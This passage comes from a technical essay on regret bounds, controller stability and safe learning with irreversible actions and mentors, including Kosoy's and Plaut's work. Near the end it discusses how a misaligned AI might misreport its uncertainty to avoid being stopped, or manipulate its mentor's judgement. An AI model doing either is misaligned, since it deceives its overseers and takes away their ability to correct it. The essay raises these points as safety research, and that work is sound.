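$$V_{t+1} - V_t \le -\frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)\, e_t^2}{m + \|x_t\|^2}$$

$V_t$ never rises, so the parameters stay bounded. It also can't fall below zero, so if the inputs are bounded, the squared errors have a finite sum and the individual errors go to zero. With $\alpha = m = 1$, inputs no larger than 1 and $V_1 = 4$, the sum is at most 8, however long the run.

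| | Regret proof | Stability proof |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the data | Any convex losses with bounded slopes | An exact linear relationship |
| Parameters | Kept in a bounded set by projection | Proved to stay bounded |
| Step size | Shrinks over time | Depends on the current input and need not shrink |
| Conclusion | Average loss approaches the best fixed parameter's | Error goes to zero |

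In this problem the stability proof also gives constant regret, because the comparator $\theta^*$ makes no errors. But the proof depends on the linear relationship being exact. If a bounded disturbance is added to $y_t$, Gibson and Acharya have to modify the algorithm, and they prove only that the parameters and errors stay bounded. In a full control problem, they would also have to prove that the inputs stay bounded. They concede that online learning theory covers much more general problems, including adversarial ones.

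### Exploration that has to fade

The same fading occurs when the controller has to learn how the system responds. In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory, the state follows $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the correction. If the learner doesn't know $A$ and $B$, it can estimate them, compute the gain $K_t$ that would be optimal if the estimates were exact, and apply

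$$u_t = K_t x_t + \xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is random noise that the learner adds in order to explore. The cost of this noise is proportional to its variance. Ignoring constants, noise with a variance of 1 adds 10,000 to the total cost over 10,000 steps, while noise whose variance falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ adds only about 200. A learner with optimal regret must therefore let its exploration fade.

Gibson and Acharya ask whether such controllers can be deployed. An aircraft in flight needs active regulation, and they argue that a controller still injecting noise is unlikely to be suitable. In their view, minimising regret means learning and regulating at the same time and doing both suboptimally. They suggest an episodic strategy that explores as much as possible in a learning phase and not at all in the control phase that follows. The learning phase resembles the trial period for which bandit theorists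 use simple regret.

The proposal is an engineering judgement rather than a theorem, and it has drawbacks. Engineers need somewhere safe to run the learning phase, and a controller that has stopped learning can't adapt if the aircraft later changes. Gibson and Acharya note that such a controller would not be "adaptive" during the control phase.

### Low regret with a stabilizing controller

Researchers in online control reply that they do prove that their controllers keep the state bounded. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, let an adversary choose both the disturbances, up to some maximum size, and the convex cost functions. Their comparator is the best linear feedback controller in hindsight, from a set of controllers that all stabilize the system. They judge it by the states it would have reached, so they are bounding policy regret.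 The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the run, the designer supplies $A$, $B$ and a stabilizing gain $K$.
2. At each step, the learner applies $u_t = -K x_t + \sum_{i=1}^{H} M_i\, w_{t-i}$, which corrects for the current state and for the last $H$ disturbances.
3. The learner observes the new state and works out the latest disturbance from $w_t = x_{t+1} - A x_t - B u_t$.
4. It takes a gradient step on the weights $M_i$, using the cost it would have incurred if it had used the current weights for the last $H$ steps. It then moves the weights back into a bounded set if necessary.

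The learner adjusts the weights and leaves $K$ fixed because the state depends linearly on the weights, which makes the cost convex in the weights. In the aircraft example, the state is nonlinear in $K$ because a gust's effect three steps later includes the factor $(1.2 - K)^3$. The effects of old disturbances fade under the stabilizing gain, so $H$ only has to grow as $\log T$. The regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

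Suppose the aircraft has $K = 0.7$, gusts are no larger than 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. If the deviation starts at zero, it never exceeds 4, however badly the learner chooses the weights. The disaster of the 50 idle steps can't happen, but the protection comes from the designer's $K$ and the limit on the weights, not from the regret bound.

Hazan and Singh call this approach online nonstochastic control. When an adversary chooses the costs and disturbances, no policy is optimal in advance, so they aim for low regret against the best policy in a benchmark class. A designer can compute a stabilizing gain for a known linear system, but they prove that deciding whether a system with degree-six polynomial dynamics can be stabilized is NP-hard.

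Later papers make similar assumptions. The stability lemma in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) requires a system that is stable without control, which excludes the aircraft example. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$ for a walking robot's controller, but assumes that the estimated systems are stable. Unmodelled noise adds a term to this bound that grows linearly with $T$ if the noise persists.

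Even switching between good controllers takes care, because a stable system can amplify a deviation for a while before reducing it. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) deals with this by keeping each controller for a minimum time. If every controller can amplify a deviation at most fivefold and then shrinks it by 10% per step, the minimum is 22 steps. The state is then guaranteed never to exceed 550 times the largest disturbance, though an engineer would want a much smaller bound.

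Low regret doesn't always require a stabilizable system. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) gives an example in which no control input can change one component of the state. That component is the same under every policy, so it cancels out of the comparison. The learner can therefore have low regret even if the component is large, which would matter to an engineer.

### When linear regret implies stability

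A regret bound sometimes implies stability. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) measures a controller's regret against the best sequence of corrections in hindsight. It proves that a fixed linear feedback controller for a linear system is asymptotically stable if and only if its regret over $T$ steps is at most $C_0 + C_w T$ for some constants $C_0$ and $C_w$.

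Learning theorists treat linear regret as failure, but an unstable controller does much worse. Suppose the loss is the squared deviation. If the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the loss grows by a factor of 1.21 and eventually exceeds any linear function of time. If the factor is 1, a constant disturbance of 1 per step produces a deviation of $t$ after $t$ steps, and the total loss over $T$ steps grows as $T^3/3$. With a factor of 0.5, the loss from the same disturbance never exceeds 4 per step.

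The theorem applies only under narrow conditions:

- The controller must be linear feedback. Its gains may follow a schedule, but they can't depend on past states or corrections, which excludes controllers that learn from them. Karapetyan and colleagues leave adaptive controllers to later work.
- The system must be linear, and some linear controller must be able to stabilize it.
- The cost must rise with the deviation at every step. Discounting breaks this condition. If each step counts half as much as the one before, an aircraft with no corrections or gusts has a total discounted cost of only about 3.6, although its deviation grows forever.
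- The regret bound must hold for every starting state and every sequence of disturbances up to a given size. A bound on expected regret is not enough.

Asymptotic stability also allows large temporary deviations. A controller that idles for 50 steps and then uses a gain of 0.7 satisfies all these conditions, but its deviation reaches 9,100.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers a controller that learns with sublinear regret, which implies that the average squared signal stays bounded. However, this only guarantees that the largest squared signal grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. The peak deviation could still grow as $T^{0.4}$, reaching about 250 after a million steps.

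### Competing with a clairvoyant controller

Goel and Hassibi combine regret with $H_\infty$ control. Their comparator knows every disturbance in advance and chooses the best possible corrections. If $J(w)$ is the learner's cost and $J^*(w)$ the comparator's, they minimise

$$\sup_{w} \frac{J(w) - J^*(w)}{\sum_t \|w_t\|^2}$$

The regret-optimal objective differs from the $H_\infty$ objective only in subtracting $J^*(w)$, the lowest cost achievable against the disturbance $w$, much as Savage's minimax regret differs from maximin. An $H_\infty$ designer prepares for the disturbances with the highest cost, even if no controller could have done better against them. Agarwal and colleagues call that approach "overly pessimistic". A regret-optimal designer counts only the cost that a better controller could have avoided.

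Goel and Hassibi solve the new problem by converting it into an ordinary $H_\infty$ problem for a system with twice as many states. In their experiments, the resulting controllers could significantly outperform standard ones across many kinds of disturbance. But the bound on regret is proportional to the total energy of the disturbances, so it grows linearly with time under a steady wind.

Liu and Seiler (2023), in *Robust Regret Optimal Control*, put several of these goals into one inequality:

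$$J(w) < \gamma_d^2 \sum_t \|w_t\|^2 + \gamma_J^2\, J^*(w)$$

Setting $\gamma_J = 0$ gives $H_\infty$ control, $\gamma_J = 1$ gives regret, and $\gamma_d = 0$ gives the competitive ratio. The definition also requires stability as a separate condition.

### Optimal controllers with no margin for error

Goel and Hassibi assume that the designer knows the dynamics, but an optimal controller can be extremely sensitive to errors in the designer's model of them. LQR doesn't have this problem when the controller measures the whole state. Its guaranteed gain margin of 6 decibels means it can tolerate an error of about a factor of two in the strength of its corrections.

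Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG*, considered controllers that receive only a noisy measurement. The optimal controller in this setting, called LQG for "linear quadratic Gaussian", estimates the state with a Kalman filter and applies the LQR gain to the estimate. Doyle concluded that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's counterexample has two states and one control input. The dynamics are $\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = x_2 + u$, and the controller sees $x_1$ plus noise. If $q$ is the weight on deviations in the cost and $\sigma$ the strength of the disturbances, the controller's gain $f$ and the filter's gain $d$ are

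$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$$

If the control input is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, the system can be stable only when $m < 1 + 1/(fd)$. With $q = \sigma = 60$, both gains are 10, so an input more than 1% too strong makes the system unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ shrink the margin towards zero. Yet when the model is accurate, this controller has the lowest possible expected cost, and therefore no expected regret against any controller that sees the same measurements.

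Hazan and Singh write that Doyle's observation drove the development of $H_\infty$ control, and that robustness may sometimes conflict with optimality. The difficulty also affects learned controllers. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the excess cost of any method that learns a stabilizing linear controller from recorded data in this setting.

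Liu and Seiler stress that a model error, unlike bounded gusts, can make a stable linear system diverge. If the aircraft's deviation grows by a factor of 1.8 per step instead of 1.2, a gain of 0.7 leaves a factor of 1.1, and the deviation grows even in still air. Their robust version of regret therefore requires stability and low regret for every system in a specified set. They tested it on simplified models of a Boeing 747 and a car's suspension.

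The comparator in that work was designed for the nominal model. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (Liu and Seiler, 2025) uses a comparator that knows the true system as well as the disturbances, though its design method relies on an approximation. This answers much of the objection about wrong models, provided the true system is in the set of models the designer allows for.

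In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) generalises from Doyle's example to argue that almost every optimal control problem more complex than LQR is intractable and fragile. If the only goal is to minimise cost, he writes, "we get cheap, fragile garbage out". Designers can build robustness into the problem, but he notes that this brings its own computational and conceptual difficulties. He thinks real robustness comes from engineering expertise, including years of simulation and pilot programmes. In another post, he warns against hoping that a robustness problem found in simple linear systems will be absent from harder nonlinear ones.

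## Irreversible actions and learning from a mentor

Designers of online controllers supply a stabilizing gain before the run, and the safest constrained learners start with a policy known to be safe. A learner without such knowledge may face a choice it can make only once, and then no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

### The two-button problem

Suppose a learner must press one of two buttons. One gives it a reward of 1 in this round and every later round, while the other gives it no reward in any round, whatever it does afterwards. The learner has no way to tell which button is which before it presses one. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses an equivalent pair of environments to show that sublinear regret is impossible without further assumptions.

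The proof takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner presses button A. It has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, so $p$ is the same in both. Over $T$ rounds, its expected regret is

$$(1-p)\,T \ \text{ if A is the good button, and } \ p\,T \ \text{ if B is.}$$

These add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. Over 10,000 rounds, every learner has an expected regret of at least 5,000 in one of the two environments. Waiting helps only if the learner finds something out while it waits.

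The regret is large because the comparator always presses the good button. If a fair coin tossed after the press decided the outcome instead, the best policy would also fail half the time, and the learner's expected regret would be zero. The proof therefore depends on the learner not knowing which button is good and having no way to find out except by pressing one, which is irreversible.

### The usual ways around the proof

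UCRL2 relies on the assumption that the MDP is communicating, which rules out every environment where something can break permanently. If we assume resets instead, the learner may fall into traps many times during training. Kosoy objects that this is unacceptable for spacecraft, surgery and rescue work if no simulation captures the physical world well enough to train in.

When regret is measured along the learner's own path, there is no lasting penalty for entering a trap. A learner that pressed the wrong button has a regret of 1 for the press and none afterwards, because all actions in Hell are equally good.

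Asymptotic optimality, which Plaut and colleagues trace to work by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter in 2011, has the same weakness. Let $h_t$ be the history that the learner has produced by time $t$, $V^\pi(h_t)$ the future reward it can expect under its own policy $\pi$, and $V^*(h_t)$ the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The learner is asymptotically optimal if

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big[ V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \big] = 0$$

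In Hell both values are zero, so the wrong press satisfies the condition immediately.

In 2021 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the agent never gets close to the highest possible reward in its true environment. However much the agent has seen, some computable environment fits its experience but offers a higher reward for a sequence of actions it has neglected. To be asymptotically optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying everything, and one of those attempts will eventually destroy or incapacitate it.

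Kosoy similarly observes that, for sufficiently general classes of environments, learners with sublinear regret in the episodic sense explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose a learner picks one of ten actions at random in 1% of rounds, and one of the ten is a trap. The risk is 0.1% per round, but the chance of avoiding the trap for 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

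### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Let the loss in each round be the probability of a disaster in that round, given that none has happened yet. Suppose a learner takes a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round, while a perfectly safe comparator takes none. The learner's total regret is $\sqrt{T}$, which is sublinear, and its average regret goes to zero. With $T = 10{,}000$ the average risk is 1%. The chance of getting through all the rounds is

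$$0.99^{10{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-44}$$

A longer horizon lowers the risk per round but makes survival less likely, because the chance of survival is about $e^{-\sqrt{T}}$. The learner is likely to survive only if its total risk across all rounds is small.

| Risk per round | Total risk | Chance of survival, $T = 10^4$ | Chance of survival, $T = 10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T^{-0.5}$ | $T^{0.5}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ | practically zero |
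| $T^{-1}$ | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| $T^{-1.25}$ | $T^{-0.25}$ | 90% | 99% |

Only the last row has subconstant regret, meaning that the total goes to zero as $T$ grows. This limit compares separate runs with different horizons. Within a single run, the sum of risks can't fall. But a designer who plans for a longer horizon sets the learner's parameters more cautiously from the start, so the total risk over the longer run is smaller than over a shorter one.

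### Delegating to a mentor

If experiments are too dangerous, the learner must get its knowledge elsewhere. Kosoy argues that this isn't a strong requirement, because for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge. The difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm, because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Kosoy therefore lets the learner ask a mentor.

In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can either act or delegate the round to a mentor (Kosoy says "advisor"). If it delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the learner sees both the action and the state that follows. The mentor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

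- The mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so it never enters a trap.
- The mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long term with probability greater than some $\varepsilon > 0$.

The second condition can be very weak. In a bandit problem no action is a trap, so even a mentor that acts at random satisfies it if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. A learner that always delegated to this mentor would have linear regret, so the learner has to do better than its mentor.

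The learner starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. One of them must be true. The learner then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and plans to follow an optimal policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the mentor might take this action under all of them, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
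3. It updates its beliefs on what it sees, and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the two-button problem, the learner delegates the first press to the mentor. If the mentor presses A, the learner can rule out every hypothesis under which A is a trap, because a mentor of this kind would never have pressed a trap.

Kosoy's learner discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, which gives it an effective horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Its regret is of order $H^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations, while a horizon of 100 million gives a regret of a million and 100 delegations. The constants can be large, since the regret bound also grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$. The theorem covers only MDPs with finitely many states, and the parameters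 have to suit a horizon chosen beforehand.

An earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats a harder case in which the learner also has to infer the reward from the mentor's behaviour. It describes the learner as having to avoid both traps and the opposite failure, "Bayesian paranoia". A paranoid learner believes that some harmless action might be disastrous, so it never tries the action and never finds out that the action is harmless. Watching a mentor take the action corrects this belief at no risk to the learner.

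### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter make caution part of the learner's objective. Their agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across a set of plausible world models. A designer can make the agent more pessimistic by including less probable models in the set.

Suppose one model has a probability of 95% and another has a probability of 5%. A new policy earns 0.9 per round under the first model and nothing under the second, while a familiar policy earns at least 0.5 under both. An agent that maximises expected reward picks the new policy, which is worth 0.855 on average, but an agent pessimistic enough to take both models seriously picks the familiar one.

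Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can defer to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that its performance at least matches the mentor's. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing any unprecedented event of a given complexity, with a probability as high as the designer likes. The agent does not need a definition of "bad" events because, if its class of models is rich enough, some plausible model predicts that an unprecedented event would end all reward, and a pessimistic agent plans for that model.

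This safety guarantee is broad and doesn't require a finite set of states, but the agent is only computable in practice when the class of models is very simple. According to Plaut and colleagues, the reward guarantee also measures performance from the state the agent has reached, so it has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted subconstant regret without Bayesian inference over whole worlds. In each round the learner sees an input $x_t$, such as a patient's scan, and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these payoffs, so if $\pi^m$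 is the mentor's policy, regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the learner with probability 97%, the regret is 0.02. The learner never observes the payoffs. This is realistic, since a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how likely a crash was.

The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. The key assumption is local generalization, which says that for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

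$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

This means that using the mentor's answer for a similar case adds little risk. If $L = 1$ and two inputs are 0.001 apart, the added risk is at most 0.1 percentage points. The distance can be based on any numerical description of the situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a poor description, and a better one would place the two cases far apart.

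Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of questions a learner asks is sublinear in $T$, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1, which means that the learner almost certainly doesn't survive even though the mentor is certain to.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe. An independent coin toss decides which, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The unsafe action is harmless at the edges of a section, and its risk rises to $L/(2f)$ in the middle, the steepest rise that local generalization allows.

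Suppose $L = 1$, the learner faces a million random inputs, and it asks 1,000 questions. With 20,000 sections, the learner asks no questions in at least 95% of them, and in those sections it is wrong about half the time. A wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 80,000. The total risk comes to about 5.9, so the learner has about a 0.3% chance of surviving. The number of sections has to be chosen with care, because with a million sections, each mistake would be so mild that even a learner that was always wrong would survive more than 60% of the time.

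### How asking for help gives subconstant regret

The coin tosses in that proof make the mentor's policy arbitrarily complicated. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the learner knows and that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. A class is simple enough if, for example, it has finite Littlestone dimension, which for two actions is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

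Simple thresholds, such as the temperature at which a part fails, have no mistake bound and so don't meet this condition. But they have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. That is enough if each input is drawn at random from a fairly spread-out distribution that the adversary chooses.

The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

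1. Before the run, the learner replaces the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives every policy on the list the same weight.
2. In each round it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability. After an answer, it lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. If it hasn't asked, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up what that policy would do.
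4. It then looks for an earlier question, about a sufficiently similar input, to which the mentor answered with this same action. If there is one, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one, because the learner acts alone only when the mentor has endorsed the same action for a nearby input. The difference between two products of numbers from 0 to 1 is at most the sum of the differences between their corresponding factors, so the regret is at most the number of mistakes times the maximum harm from each.

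If an input consists of $n$ numbers, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes $T^{1/(2n+1)}$ mistakes, each of which adds at most $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$ to the risk. For $n = 1$:

| | $T = 10^6$ | $T = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Added risk per mistake | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Total added risk | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of rounds with a question | 10% | 3% |

On a longer run, the learner makes more mistakes, but each one matters less because the learner requires closer matches before it acts alone. In general the regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, which tends to zero as the run length $T$ grows. Since the learner never uses the payoffs, the same run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that allows local generalization.

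The bound is relative to the mentor, so it means little if the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

### From avoiding disaster to earning reward

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may be of little use. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to MDPs with rewards, traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They call these multichain MDPs. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, where each follows its own path from the same starting state. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the regret is nearly $T$.

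The proof builds the learner in three reductions. The numbers below are for one-dimensional states with $T = 10^6$ and $L = 1$, and they leave out constants and logarithms.

1. **Fewer answers.** Take an algorithm that learns the correct action after every round, and let it learn only from about $k$ rounds chosen at random. If its regret over $k$ rounds is $R(k)$, the new algorithm's regret is at most $\frac{T}{k} R(k)$, because each chosen round stands for $T/k$ rounds. Here $k$ is about 32,000, and the new algorithm makes about 32 mistakes.
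2. **Cheaper mistakes.** Add the check for unfamiliar states. With a distance limit of 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total is about 0.032.
3. **From risk to reward.** Use the same algorithm in the MDP. Its regret there is at most $T + 1$ times its total added risk, or about 32,000.

The first reduction relies on realizability. Because the mentor's policy is in the class, some policy in the class predicts the mentor perfectly, so $R(k)$ stays very small. The usual bounds of order $\sqrt{k}$ would be too weak for the last step.

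The third reduction is the surprising one, since avoiding disaster doesn't normally earn any reward. Let $s_t^m$ be the states that the mentor would have visited, $s_t$ the learner's states and $a_t$ its actions. The regret splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ r(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) \big] + \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t, a_t) \big]$$

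The second sum is the reward lost by acting differently from the mentor in the learner's own states, which is small because the learner seldom does so. The first sum is the reward lost by being in worse states than the mentor. For this sum, Plaut and colleagues apply local generalization to the transition probabilities, so that the mentor's action for a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. They can then count any departure from where the mentor's action would have led as a "catastrophe", even if nothing bad happens. The learner's guarantee holds for every payoff function at once, so it also covers a payoff function defined this way. With a total added risk of 0.032, the distributions of the two paths differ by at most about 3% in any round, and the reward in any round is at most 1.

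Regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. For anything but the simplest descriptions of a state, however, the exponent is very close to 1:

| Numbers describing a state | Exponent | Horizon at which average regret falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | $10^4$ |
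| 2 | 0.83 | $10^6$ |
| 10 | 0.95 | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 0.995 | $10^{202}$ |

Even ignoring constant factors, a learner with ten-dimensional states would need more rounds than any system could run. The learner can act alone only after asking about a nearby state, and the number of small regions it must cover grows exponentially with the dimension. Irreversibility does not appear to be the cause, because Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinite MDPs has the same exponent, even though every error in that setting is recoverable. Data collected before the run could considerably reduce the number of questions.

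Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this one does not require finite lists of states and hypotheses, but its learner only aims to match the mentor. Kosoy's learner can approach the best possible policy with a mediocre mentor, provided the mentor is safe and occasionally right.

### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may not be available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The learner already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. In each round it sees an input and either follows the policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives no information. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose an arbitrarily large amount.

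An input's familiarity is measured by its distance from the origin, where the policy's reward is known to be positive. The reward can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so conditions may get worse gradually but not suddenly. This assumption lets the learner avoid the two-button problem, because it can try slightly unfamiliar inputs at limited risk.

Two theorems show the limits of this approach. The first is that a learner that always follows its policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Standard bandit algorithms such as UCB1 do something similar when they start by trying every action once. The second is that no learner can have sublinear regret if every input is at distance $T$. If the policy earns 1 everywhere, always abstaining loses $T$, but if its reward is $1 - L\|x\|$, a single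 attempt loses about $LT$.

For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, the following learner works:

1. Draw a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin, and abstain whenever an input falls outside it.
2. Divide the ball into small cubes. Follow the policy in each cube until the results show that its average reward there is negative, then abstain in that cube for good.

With $L = 1$ and a million rounds, the radius is about 14, so apart from noise no attempt can lose more than about 14. If inputs have $n$ dimensions, the regret is at most of order

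$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}} (\ln T)^{n+1} + T \cdot \Pr\big[\|x\| \ge \ln T\big]$$

The last term is the reward the learner misses by abstaining outside the ball. The whole bound is sublinear for every fixed distribution, but even with $n = 1$ and constants ignored, the first term exceeds $T$ until the horizon reaches about 25 million.

Liaw and Plaut concede that no error in their model is irreparable at every horizon, since enough later rewards can make up for any finite loss. Later rewards cannot make up for a death or a destroyed machine. Their model also requires an action that is always safe, but even doing nothing may be unsafe for a car in fast traffic.

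There is some evidence that abstaining helps in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools. Telling the models to quit in risky or unclear situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. Plaut notes that the experiment can't show whether quitting made the difference or whether any reminder about safety would have had the same effect.

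### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The theorems of Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut calls this assumption unrealistic, and his group's experiments with the video game CoinRun suggest that it is a serious limitation. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because it had learned to go right.

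The researchers then let the agent hand over to a mentor when a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar. Several established detectors did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin, and because running to the wall does no harm in this game. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late.

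### Does the mentor know what is safe?

A mentor's judgement is most reliable in situations the mentor understands, but an AI system might carry out a plan that takes it far outside them. If the AI half builds a nuclear reactor and then asks a mentor who knows nothing about reactors what to do next, the answer may well be dangerous. Kosoy's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the mentor is safe in every state, including those that only the AI would have reached.

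Kosoy accepts that this is a real problem and has proposed that the mentor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the AI can read and continue. A sensible mentor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so an AI that takes only steps the mentor might have taken would have to write the explanation first. To the objection that this is simply a demand for transparency, Kosoy replies that the transparency would follow from the rule about safe actions, so designers wouldn't need a separate technique to get it. No theorem supports the proposal yet, and it works only if the AI's explanations are as honest as the mentor's would be.

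The AI might also damage the mentor's judgement, for instance through manipulation. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for "corrupt states", in which the mentor's behaviour is no longer informative. The learner can treat these like traps and learn to avoid them from the mentor's earlier behaviour. This works only if a mentor left alone stays out of such states and handing control to the mentor has no side effects of its own.

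The multichain result offers a different kind of protection, which comes from imitation. Its learner visits nearly the same distribution of states as the mentor would have, so it rarely gets into situations that the mentor would not have reached alone. Imitation also limits what the learner can achieve. A system that is useful because it does things no person could do will visit states where nobody has the knowledge that Kosoy wants to transfer.

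### Would a misaligned system ask?

All these algorithms ask for help because the designer wrote that step into them. A trained neural network asks for help only if training produces that behavior, and a system with goals of its own might not ask if it expects the mentor to stop it. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking.

Plaut replies that the approach is meant for training, not for catching a misaligned system after deployment. In Plaut's view, designers should build an agent that is uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it pursue that objective. This is a fair reply about the purpose of the theorems, but it leaves the hardest step to the training process. The regret bounds show what follows if a system asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar, but they give no method for making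 a neural network do that.

There might also not be enough people to answer the learner's questions. In the one-dimensional example, the multichain learner asks about 32,000 questions in a million rounds, again ignoring constant factors, and in higher dimensions it asks in most rounds. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but expects that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. Plaut gives this as a reason to study learners that can be cautious on their own.

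## Regret bounds as a theory of intelligent agents

Vanessa Kosoy's learner with a mentor is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The agenda relies on regret more explicitly than any other approach to alignment. Kosoy first outlined it in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

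Kosoy compares the role of such a theory to that of proofs in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't stop people from choosing weak passwords, but engineers can learn from it which assumptions they have to check. Experiments alone give less confidence, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results will hold for larger systems or different designs. Kosoy also argues that abstract questions about agents matter to alignment. If nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has it for reasons nobody understands is probably misaligned.

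### From the average world to the actual one

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward. Kosoy objects that no computer can run AIXI, and that being optimal on average over its prior doesn't show that it does well in any particular environment, including the one we live in. The second objection would apply even with an infinitely fast computer.

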